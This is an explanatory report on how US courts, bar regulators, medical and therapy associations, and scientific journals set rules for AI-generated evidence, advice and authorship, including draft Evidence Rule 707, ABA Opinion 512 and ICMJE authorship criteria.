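Oaths, the threat of prison and cross-examination do not work on software. The law does not treat a program as having a conscience that an oath could bind, and prison cannot deter it. A lawyer could question a chatbot, but the replies would be new output, perhaps from a later version of the model, and the chatbot would face no consequences for being wrong. The engineers who might explain a mistake are usually not in the courtroom. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could testify in some wider sense, but courts have no procedure for taking testimony from one.

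Courts can admit machine output because the hearsay rule covers only statements by a *person*. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of re-entering the country illegally said that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a labelled marker that the program had placed at the agents' GPS coordinates, north of the border. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, because the program, not a person, had made the assertion. The remaining question was whether the program worked properly.

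The law treats machine output as a thing, like a photograph, and does not apply the tests that a human speaker would have to pass. Jeffrey Bellin, a professor at Vanderbilt Law School, thinks this leaves a serious gap. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. He proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could still admit some of them, since the hearsay rule has many exceptions for statements likely to be reliable.

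### Rule 702 and the gap beside it

The committee chose a different model, the expert witness. Ordinary witnesses testify to what they saw or heard. An expert may also give an opinion, and Rule 702 sets the conditions. The witness must have the necessary knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the side calling the witness must convince the judge that each of these is more likely true than not:

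- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The *Daubert* standard, which comes from a 1993 Supreme Court decision, guides trial judges in deciding whether to admit expert testimony. They consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method, how often it goes wrong, and whether other specialists accept it. An expert who passes still faces cross-examination in front of the jury.

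If an expert relies on software, the judge examines the software too. But a party may offer the software's output without calling an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. That witness gives no opinion of their own, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

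Rule 901(b)(9) does apply, but it is easier to satisfy. The party must describe the process and offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace a live witness. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal through a study of court opinions.

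### Draft Rule 707

In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish a draft rule that would close the gap. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Justice Department cast the dissenting vote. Draft Rule 707 covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness. If Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence coming from a witness, the judge could admit it only if it met the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. As an example of evidence the rule would cover, the committee described an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, that concluded a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

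The Standing Committee, which supervises the federal rules committees, agreed to send the draft AI evidence rule out for comment without endorsing it. "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," Furman said soon after, in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, and the Evidence Committee held two hearings in January. The five rules committees together received about 400 letters on a dozen proposals, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* called Rule 707 the most prominent proposal. Minutes attached to Furman's report record 59 written comments on the rule by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

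Many of the critics disliked the phrase "machine-generated", including groups that are not natural allies. According to Proskauer, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the rule could impose a higher standard on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, observed that the words would literally cover a computer printout (WLF 2026).

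Others thought the rule unnecessary. The Justice Department said that Rule 702 and judges' general powers already covered the problem, and that litigants were not yet offering AI evidence in this way. A witness at the first hearing, whose testimony appears in a packet published by U.S. Courts (2026), quoted a commentary that called the committee's examples improbable, since presenting highly technical output without an expert would be risky for the party doing so. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* reports that the ABA also called the rule redundant. That article appears on an expert-witness directory and includes a disclosure that it was partly written by AI.

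Federal public defenders answered that such evidence was already reaching the courts. Nicole Owens, the federal defender in Idaho, distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy data from phones. She said an exact copy of a phone may need no expert, but if someone then feeds the copy into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, the tool is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that a judge today could admit such an analysis through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny, which she considered untenable. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

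Both sides have an interest here, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to respond to it. The defenders support their case with examples, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Another objection, made in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), is that judges would have to become experts on the reliability of training data. Some commenters feared that the cost of analysing complex AI would favour rich litigants. Others worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would make it seem acceptable to leave experts out.

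### The revision of May 2026

The committee met on 7 May 2026 to consider three revised versions. The first would always require a party to use an expert to persuade the judge that the AI was reliable. The second would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The third would require an expert at trial as well, so that the jury always saw someone cross-examined.

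Members preferred the second version. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines in words from a federal statute, and it drops the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice. The rule would not apply to facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

Only the third version would have reserved the role of expert witness for a human. Under the second, an AI opinion can go to the jury without a human expert once a judge has found it reliable. In its draft note to the rule, the committee concedes that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that a machine is right.

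Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system works, judges should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party could overcome this with evidence about the system's training and a low error rate. The wording quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), from December, does not mention an expert. The May version adds that the party must make this showing "through an expert".

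### One crash, with and without an expert

Suppose a truck hits a car and the car's driver sues. AI software estimates from photographs of the road that the truck was travelling at 59 miles an hour in a 55 zone. Any such estimate relies partly on basic physics. If a vehicle skids to a stop, its speed at the start was roughly √(2μgd), where μ is the friction between tyres and road, g is gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and d is the length of the skid. A 50-metre skid with a friction value of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, gives 26.2 metres per second, or 59 miles an hour. If the road was wet and the true value was 0.5, the speed was 22.1 metres per second, or about 50 miles an hour, and the truck was not speeding.

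If the driver calls an engineer who ran the software, the judge asks under Rule 702 whether anyone has tested it on trucks and wet roads. If the judge admits the opinion, the trucking company's lawyer can ask the engineer, under oath and in front of the jury, which friction value the software used and what result a value of 0.5 gives. Neither draft of Rule 707 would change this, because both apply only when there is no expert witness.

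Under present rules, the driver could try to do without an expert and call a paralegal who uploaded the photographs and printed the software's result. The trucking company would object that the printout is really expert opinion. Many judges would probably agree and insist on an engineer, as the Justice Department argues. But a judge could also treat the printout as a question of authentication and admit it on evidence that the software generally gets speeds right. The company's lawyer could then cross-examine only the paralegal, who doesn't know what a friction value is.

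If the driver offered the printout without an engineer's testimony, the 2025 draft would require the judge to apply the four tests to it. The driver might try to pass them with published validation studies, but would struggle if those studies covered only dry roads. Under the 2026 revision, the driver would also have to give notice and would ordinarily need an engineer to explain the software to the judge. Roth understood this to allow a written statement in some cases. If the judge was satisfied, the driver could still show the jury the result with no engineer on the stand.

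The friction value would therefore probably come up before trial, but the company would have to hire its own engineer to tell the jury about it. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a corporate defence group, raised this weakness in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asking whether the parties can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when no sponsoring expert is available for cross-examination.

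### Where the draft stands

The committee agreed in May that the revised text would need a new round of public comment, but decided not to start one yet. In June, according to Proskauer, the Standing Committee left the rule for further study, along with a separate draft on deepfakes (fabricated recordings, images or documents that pass for real ones).

Draft Rule 901(c) covers deepfakes, which might show a real person saying something they never said, while Rule 707 covers output that a party admits came from AI. A party who alleges that an item is a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side must then prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee considered this draft less urgent because only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had encountered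 a deepfake challenge. Fewer than half of the judges surveyed responded, and the figure cannot include fakes that nobody noticed.

The committee planned a mini-conference on both drafts for its autumn meeting, with one panel of AI specialists and another of trial lawyers. PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* gives the date and place as 15 October in Boston. On 16 October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could challenge US courts, although few cases had come to light. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as moving towards shelving the AI rules.

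Canada is trying both non-binding guidance and formal rules. In October, the Canadian Judicial Council published guidance on digital evidence alongside its AI guidelines. The guidance is not binding and relies on existing tools, including authentication and cross-examination (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is writing formal rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases, and the text is expected in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

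The US Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026), no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years, and the wait might show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. Until a rule takes effect, each trial judge decides whether a jury may hear an AI opinion without an expert.

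## Written rules for lawyers, doctors and therapists

A machine's absolution or verdict has no effect, but lawyers, doctors and therapists mostly give advice, which affects people whoever gives it. A tenant can keep a flat by following a chatbot's suggestion, and a patient can get sicker from its bad advice. The rules for these professions are therefore mostly about who is responsible for the advice.

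All three professions regulate AI in much the same way. They apply members' existing duties, such as competence and confidentiality, treat AI as a tool or an assistant, and hold the licence holder responsible for whatever it produces. Psychologists had a similar rule long before ChatGPT. Under the American Psychological Association's 2002 ethics code, they remain responsible for interpreting a test properly even if an automated service scores and interprets it.

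This method requires no new legal power and very little technical knowledge, since a board can judge a doctor's conduct without judging the software. But it does not help when someone asks a chatbot directly about an eviction notice or a panic attack.

### A lawyer's duties under Opinion 512

Bar regulators in California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania, all listed in Business Law Today, had issued their own guidance by the time the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024. Muchman (2024), who sat on the committee, presented the opinion to bar examiners as guidance on lawyers' ethical obligations. It goes through lawyers' existing duties in turn and creates no new ones.

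The first is competence. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, and must check its output. How much they check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already read a smaller batch and found the tool's summaries of those contracts accurate, they need not necessarily read all the rest.

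The strength of human review by sampling depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 summaries chosen at random from 1,000 and finds no mistakes. A tool that gets 6% of summaries wrong would still pass that test about once in 22 tries (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). So the lawyer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 6%, but that could still mean nearly 60 bad summaries. That may be fine for sorting old leases, but not for a merger in which one missed clause could ruin the deal.

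The committee worried that tools that learn from what users type might later reveal one client's confidential information to somebody else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client has to understand the risk.

Lawyers must tell a client that they used AI if the client asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle a case that the software predicts the client will lose at trial. They must check citations and legal analysis before filing them in court, and correct any false statement they have already made to the court. Managing lawyers must set a clear policy on AI, train their staff, and look into a vendor's security much as they would for any outside contractor.

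The committee's rules on fees have drawn the most criticism. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. If it takes 15 minutes to give the tool the facts for a pleading, the lawyer can bill for those 15 minutes and for reviewing the draft. At $300 an hour, a pleading that once took four hours and cost $1,200 would cost $300 with 15 minutes of input and 45 minutes of review. The committee added that charging the same flat fee as before may also be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster.

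LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* supports the committee's acceptance that lawyers may use AI, but argues that the opinion "misfires" on fees. The hourly rule does pass the saving directly to the client. The flat-fee rule is easier to criticise, because lawyers who must cut their price whenever the work gets faster have little reason to invest in speed, and fixed prices are often the ones people of modest means can afford.

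### Relying solely on the tool

The committee comes closest to reserving a role for humans when it discusses professional judgment. Lawyers may start from AI's analysis or first draft, but they "may not abdicate their responsibilities by relying solely on a GAI [generative AI] tool" for tasks that call for such judgment, such as advising clients or negotiating their claims.

The word "solely" means that a lawyer may send a client advice that began as a chatbot's analysis, provided the lawyer has thought it through, but a firm may not let the chatbot answer the client unattended. The Florida Bar had drawn a similar line in January 2024, in Opinion 24-1, for chatbots that greet visitors on a law firm's website. Under the opinion, such a chatbot should identify itself as a chatbot, and firms should be wary of one so welcoming that it starts giving legal advice.

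The opinion's warnings about accuracy are based on older models. It cites a 2024 Stanford study, which found that leading legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Companies have since replaced the models behind those tools several times, so the figure doesn't show current error rates. The rule against sole reliance on AI would still apply to a perfect research tool, because it rests on the lawyer's judgment and participation. But by the committee's reasoning, a tool with a better record needs less checking. The committee even thought it conceivable that lawyers would one day have to use AI to do some tasks competently.

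Later opinions have mostly addressed particular uses. In February 2025 the Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-205 distinguished open systems, which may reuse what a lawyer enters, from closed ones, which keep it within the firm's control. In December the New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6 asked lawyers to get clients' consent before using software to record and summarise calls with them, and to check the result.

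The ABA's Formal Opinion 517, from July 2025, addresses discrimination in jury selection. Lawyers may strike a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race or sex. A lawyer who follows a program's recommendations may be committing misconduct if the result is unlawful discrimination, just as if a client or a jury consultant had suggested the strikes. The committee expects lawyers to learn in general terms how the program ranks people, and a lawyer may have to answer for a bias the vendor built in if the lawyer should have noticed it.

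### Software that advises the public

Opinion 512 is addressed to lawyers, so it does not govern companies that sell legal help directly to the public. Those companies are subject to the law on unauthorised practice. States generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and each state defines what counts as practising law. Courts and prosecutors can enforce the ban against companies as well as people. The ABA's Model Rule 5.5 also forbids lawyers to help anyone else break the ban.

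Courts have usually distinguished legal information from legal advice. Anyone may publish a book on eviction law, but someone who reads a tenant's notice and tells him which defence to raise is applying the law to one person's facts, which is the core of what lawyers do. Non-lawyers may generally type up a form exactly as a customer dictates it, but may not choose the customer's answers.

In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the operators of a website that prepared bankruptcy papers had practised law without a licence. The site determined where a customer's information belonged and which property the customer could protect from creditors, and it was advertised as an expert system.

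The other case began in Texas, where a committee that enforces the ban sued the maker of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and then filled in wills and contracts. In 1999 a federal judge barred its sale in the state. Within months the legislature changed the statute so that software sold with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice would not count as the practice of law. An appeals court then threw out the judge's order. The rule limited deployment only until lawmakers decided that Texans should be able to buy the program.

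A chatbot goes further than either product, because it can read the tenant's notice, ask about the rent and draft the reply. That looks like practising law under the reasoning of *Reynoso*. The chatbot's maker could answer that it sells a general tool and that the tenant decides what to ask. In Texas, it could also point to the exemption. This disagreement is central to the insurer Nippon's suit against OpenAI.

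Critics of the ban compare the chatbot with the legal help poor people get now. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The critics argue that without the chatbot, these people will represent themselves or give up rather than go to a lawyer. On this view, the ban prevents bad advice only by leaving people without any, and it also protects lawyers' income.

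Upsolve, a non-profit group in New York, claimed a constitutional right to train volunteers who are not lawyers to help people fill in a one-page answer to a debt-collection suit. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that the state could not enforce its ban on practicing law without a license against the volunteers, because giving advice is speech. An appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2025 and sent the case back, holding that the judge had applied too strict a test. A company whose AI product gives advice could make the same argument as Upsolve.

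Defenders of the ban reasonably reply that a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer is also badly placed to notice that a chatbot has given him a deadline from another state. If he misses the correct deadline, he has no licensed adviser to complain about. He may also have given the chatbot facts that a lawyer would have had to keep secret.

Neither side has settled how good the advice has to be. The 92% figure measures need, and a study of chatbot error rates would not show whether tenants did better with a chatbot than with no help. Utah's Supreme Court took a more practical approach in 2020 by opening a regulatory sandbox for legal services. Companies without the usual lawyer ownership can apply to offer legal help there, including through software, and must report data on complaints and harm.

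### Doctors and the duty to have a reason

In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, its policy of April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards warns boards against overreach because they regulate physicians, not tools. It says the physician is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and should answer for any harm. It also says boards should give more scrutiny to a physician's use of a tool the more closely the tool's work resembles the practice of medicine.

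Physicians may use AI to support a decision, but they must then respond to its recommendation. If they follow it, they should be ready to explain why it was right for the patient. If they reject it, they should write down the reason, which would generally be that following it would have fallen below the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonable physician would give.

Suppose a tool reads the tests of a patient with chest pain and recommends sending her home. The doctor follows the recommendation without thinking about it, and the patient is fine. The doctor may still have fallen short of the policy, because a good outcome does not make up for having no reason for the decision. If the doctor keeps her overnight instead, the notes should explain why, and the doctor should be prepared to defend the decision if she catches an infection on the ward. The Federation wants independent judgment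 in both cases. In practice, a busy doctor may find it easier to agree with the software, since disagreeing requires a written explanation that could become evidence in a later complaint.

The Federation also does not want boards to ban "black box" tools, which may help patients even though nobody can follow how they work. It still expects a physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its answer. This standard is hard to meet with a language model, because even its developers only partly understand its inner workings. A doctor can check whether a recommendation fits the evidence and the patient, but would often be guessing at how the model arrived at it.

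Physicians remain responsible for the accuracy of notes that AI writes. Inadequate record-keeping was already a basis for 6% of medical boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

Under the policy, physicians should get informed consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care, and should tell the patient when and how they use it. They must also be able to explain the diagnosis and the options themselves, because consent should come from a conversation, not a software-generated list of risks. These requirements are demanding if AI use is widespread, and a 2026 survey that Sherman cites found that 81% of US physicians used AI, with an average of 2.3 uses each. The Federation left it to boards to write disclosure rules that avoid needless paperwork.

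Lawyers have disagreed over what the policy means for chatbots. In *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), Akin told clients that the Federation advises against using them with patients in place of human interaction. The policy's prose contains no such advice and mentions chatbots only as an existing tool for educating patients and for triage (sorting them by urgency). The idea may have come from a chart in the policy that ranks uses by risk. Two lawyers at Orrick, writing on JD Supra, describe the chart as placing administrative work at the low end and decision support at the high end, with chatbots and talk therapy slightly below decision support. A high-risk ranking calls for closer scrutiny but does not amount to advice against use.

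Parts of the policy have aged. The Federation wrote that AI tools were not "yet capable" of replacing a physician's judgment, and put the largest language model at about 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, has since reported a perfect score on question sets in the style of the US licensing exam. Exam questions come with the relevant facts already picked out, so this does not prove that a system could run a clinic. But the Federation can no longer rely on the claim that AI tools are not yet capable. Its rule that physicians must answer for harm still holds, because it does not depend on how good the software is.

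The policy gives boards much less guidance when no physician is involved. For such cases, it advises them to examine how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they keep oversight of those who provide care, "human or otherwise". Sherman told regulators that the existing analysis "starts to strain" with autonomous tools. Utah's medical board ran into this problem when it failed to stop the state's trial of AI prescription renewals. In May FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft guidance on AI that works with little or no direct supervision.

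### The medical associations

The AMA has taken a firmer position than the Federation. At its annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) presents the policies as part of a push for physician-directed care.

The most specific policy is aimed at health insurers, which use AI to help decide what treatment they will pay for. The AMA opposes using autonomous or semi-autonomous systems in place of a physician's review of those decisions. It also wants regular audits of these systems, with extra ones whenever the insurer changes the model or the guidelines. Doctors have a financial interest in getting treatment paid for, but so do their patients, and a patient whose insurer refuses a scan has good reason to want a person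 to look at the case. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that delegates also want regulations requiring any use of AI in healthcare to be physician-led.

In August the AMA issued a framework insisting that doctors remain central to care. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, discussed it in the context of the debate over whether AI will replace them. Gleeson (2026), in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*, reported that the AMA added a framework in October for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as give advice. In November the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announced a policy that the answer is "Not AI". Washington's medical commission is drafting a similar statement that only human beings can hold a licence.

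A rule on licences reserves the title and legal standing of a physician, but does not by itself settle which tasks need a licence. An AI that renews prescriptions under a state waiver, for example, can do so without a licence while the waiver lasts. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* tries to close this gap by separating AI that supports care from the practice of medicine. The AMA can argue for that boundary, but state legislatures decide where it lies.

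The AMA has also been protecting its members' title in matters that don't involve AI. At the June meeting it opposed calling physicians "providers", according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. It gave patient safety and understanding as its reasons. These are plausible, since patients do get confused about who is treating them, but one would also expect this position from an association protecting its members' standing.

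The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted its statement in Porto in October 2025, but the statement does not directly bind physicians. Its central principle, "physician-in-the-loop", requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care (WMA, 2025). Taken literally, this is the strictest review rule in any of the medical texts, because it does not allow physicians to review only a sample of outputs or to check them afterwards.

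The preamble is looser and hard to reconcile with the review rule. In it, the association accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, as long as humans remain accountable. UpDoc, an AI agent that US regulators cleared in December 2025, adjusts patients' insulin doses between visits within limits that a clinician has set. The review rule would require a physician to approve each change before the patient acted on it, but under the preamble the clinician's limits might be enough. The association doesn't list the well-defined tasks, so a national body could defend either reading.

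The association and the Federation both give the physician final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, but they differ on liability. The association wants developers, hospitals and doctors to share legal liability in proportion to their part in the harm, which would address some of the AMA's complaint about Washington's draft policy. It also asks that patients be able, where feasible, to refuse AI and have a human assess them, and that doctors keep practising the skills they hand to AI so that they can take over when a system fails.

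Specialist bodies have tended to agree that AI should support physicians. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, has held since 2024 that AI is no substitute for a physician's judgment and repeated this in August, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

### Therapists

Therapists have more reason than most professionals to claim that the human is part of the treatment, since much of what they offer is a relationship. But their associations, like those of other professions, have based their rules for members on accountability. In June 2025 the American Psychological Association (APA) published ethical guidance on AI for psychologists who treat patients. Under the guidance, psychologists should tell patients about the AI they use and get their consent, and check its output for mistakes and bias. They may use AI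 to add to their judgment but not to replace it, and should make the final decisions themselves.

The American Counseling Association, whose members include school and mental health counsellors, had given similar advice through a working group on AI. It asks counsellors to explain AI's limits to clients and warns them not to rely on it alone for a diagnosis. It also advises clients not to turn to AI in a crisis.

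In November 2025 the APA also addressed the public, in a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps. It advised people not to use them as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. It cited the lack of evidence that they work, the lack of regulation to keep users safe, and the risk that people come to depend on them. It was especially worried about teenagers and other vulnerable users.

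The first two reasons could stop applying. Researchers can run trials, legislatures can regulate, and the chatbots of late 2025 are already old. The APA seems to accept this, because it has said it can imagine safe and useful chatbots built with help from psychology experts and tested by researchers. So it has advised people against the products now on sale but, unlike the AMA with the physician's licence, has not reserved the therapist's role for humans in principle.

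Many users of these products have no therapist, often because they cannot afford one or would have to wait months. In its advice to clients, the counselling association assumes that they have a counsellor to go back to. The professions have therefore asked governments for help. The APA pressed the Federal Trade Commission in early 2025 to act on chatbots that pose as therapists, and the AMA urged Congress in April 2026 to strengthen safeguards on mental health chatbots. A few states have passed laws on AI therapy.

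| Text | Reserved for a person | When a person must review | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Work that needs a lawyer's judgment, such as advising clients and negotiating | Before use, though a tested sample may do for summaries | Software that advises the public with no lawyer involved |
| Unauthorised practice laws | Legal advice on a particular person's case | No review rule, since a lawyer must do the work | Whether a chatbot's maker is practising law |
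| FSMB policy, 2024 | Judgment about what to do with AI's advice | Before the physician acts on it | Tools that act without a physician |
| AMA policies, 2026 | The physician's licence, and review of insurers' coverage decisions | Before a coverage decision, with audits afterwards | Which tasks count as practising medicine, a matter for legislatures |
| WMA statement, 2025 | Final authority over diagnosis and treatment | Before any output shapes care | Which well-defined tasks AI may do alone |
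| Psychological and counselling associations | Final decisions about a patient's care | Before the therapist relies on the output | Whether a well-tested chatbot could provide therapy |

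## Written rules on authorship and peer review

Scientific journals settled their main rule on AI about eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, while the Federation of State Medical Boards took almost a year and a half to adopt its AI policy. The journals had reason to hurry because a few had already listed the chatbot as an author. A nursing education journal published an editorial by a researcher and ChatGPT, and later issued a correction that removed the chatbot from the byline.

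### How the rule spread

The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) recommended on 20 January 2023 that journals refuse chatbots as authors. On 24 January, *Nature* ruled that no language model could be an author and that researchers who used one had to describe the use in the paper's methods or acknowledgements. The editors reasoned that an author has to answer for the work.

Two days later Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, went further. He banned AI authors and AI-generated text, figures and images, and warned that the journal would treat a breach as scientific misconduct. Authors already had to certify that their work was original, and Thorp argued that text from ChatGPT was not. His argument rests more on authenticity than on accountability, since it would rule out even a flawless paragraph that the author had checked and was ready to defend.

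*Science* ended its ban on AI text after ten months. In November 2023 it began to accept such text if authors disclosed the tool and how they had used it, including the prompts, but it kept the ban on AI authors. FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, has since made the same change. Its 2026 rules forbade authors to generate text with language models. For 2027 they may do so if they disclose it, but they still cannot list an AI system as an author (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

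Enforcement probably explains some of this. An editor can check a byline at a glance, but enforcing a ban on AI text requires detection software and then an argument with any author who denies using AI. A text ban also does the most harm to researchers who write in a second language, since AI editing helps them most.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group whose recommendations many medical journals adopt, added a rule in May 2023 that chatbots may not be listed as authors. The European Association of Science Editors gave the same advice in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) and urged journals to report regularly on how well authors follow their AI policies.

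### The four tests of authorship

The ICMJE had criteria for authorship long before chatbots. They keep people off the byline who only raised the money or ran the department. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must do all four of these things:

1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the paper or review it critically;
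3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An AI can pass the first test. A model that finds a proof or analyses a trial's data has contributed more than many human co-authors. It can also pass the second, because language models routinely draft text.

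WAME holds that a chatbot fails the third test, approval of the manuscript. A chatbot will readily type that it approves, so the objection must be about the effect of approval. A human co-author who refuses to approve can hold up a paper, but nobody has to stop for a chatbot's refusal. Even if a developer built a system whose refusal did block submission, the journal would still want to know who would answer for the approval, so the third test relies on the fourth, accountability.

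The ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". In practice, a responsible author has to answer questions about the work and face the consequences if it is wrong. If a reader writes in two years after publication because the numbers in a table don't add up, someone has to find the data and explain. If the explanation fails, the journal can retract the paper and the author's university can investigate, and the author may lose their job. A chatbot has no job to lose, and its maker may have retired the model by then.

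The criteria exclude AI almost entirely because of accountability, and better models will not change that. But the criteria produce an odd outcome when AI does most of the research. Suppose a doctor asks a model to look for something interesting in a public dataset, and the model picks the question, runs the analysis and writes the paper. The doctor reads it critically, approves it and accepts responsibility. That meets the last three criteria, but the doctor has hardly made the substantial contribution required by the first. The model meets the first two and fails the fourth. Read strictly, the criteria leave the paper with no author. The committee could reply that a doctor who checked the analysis helped to interpret the data, though that stretches the word "substantial".

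### Section V: authors, reviewers and editors

ICMJE (2026) announced in January that AI now had its own section, Section V, with duties for reviewers and editors as well as authors.

| | May | Should not | Should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Use AI for writing, analysis or figures, if they check the output | List or cite AI as an author, or cite its output as a primary source | Which tool they used and how, in the cover letter and the paper |
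| Reviewers | Use AI if the journal's policy allows it or the journal gives permission | Upload a manuscript to a system that may not keep it confidential, unless the journal explicitly permits it | Any use, to the journal |
| Editors | Use AI for copy-editing, and for extras such as podcasts and patient summaries | Upload a manuscript to such a system without the authors' permission | The journal's use of AI in copy-editing and production |

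Authors report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, where they also thank human copy-editors. They report AI data analysis in the methods, because readers need to know about it to repeat the study. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a journal may treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct in some circumstances. The committee lets the editor decide which circumstances qualify.

ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* acknowledges that editors' dependence on authors' honesty is a weak point. It tells editors to ask authors about AI use, to be alert to the possibility that authors will not disclose it, and to judge AI-written content in context. It considers correcting grammar with AI generally acceptable but does not exempt it from disclosure, so an author who follows the text literally would have to report a spell-checker that runs on a language model.

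Section V does not require a person to decide whether to accept or reject a paper. The committee asks each journal to have a policy on AI in review, but a journal could write a permissive one.

### Two approaches to AI in peer review

Confidentiality is the usual reason for keeping AI out of peer review. A manuscript is private until a journal publishes it, and a reviewer who pastes it into a chatbot takes the same risk as a lawyer who pastes in a client's file. The journals of the American Association for Thoracic Surgery forbid reviewers to evaluate manuscripts with generative AI, and the association's *Use of artificial intelligence in the peer review process* cites confidentiality and authors' rights. The ban is wider than confidentiality requires, because a model running on the journal's own computers would keep the manuscript private.

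In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, also barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them, because nobody could guarantee where the tools would send or store the contents.

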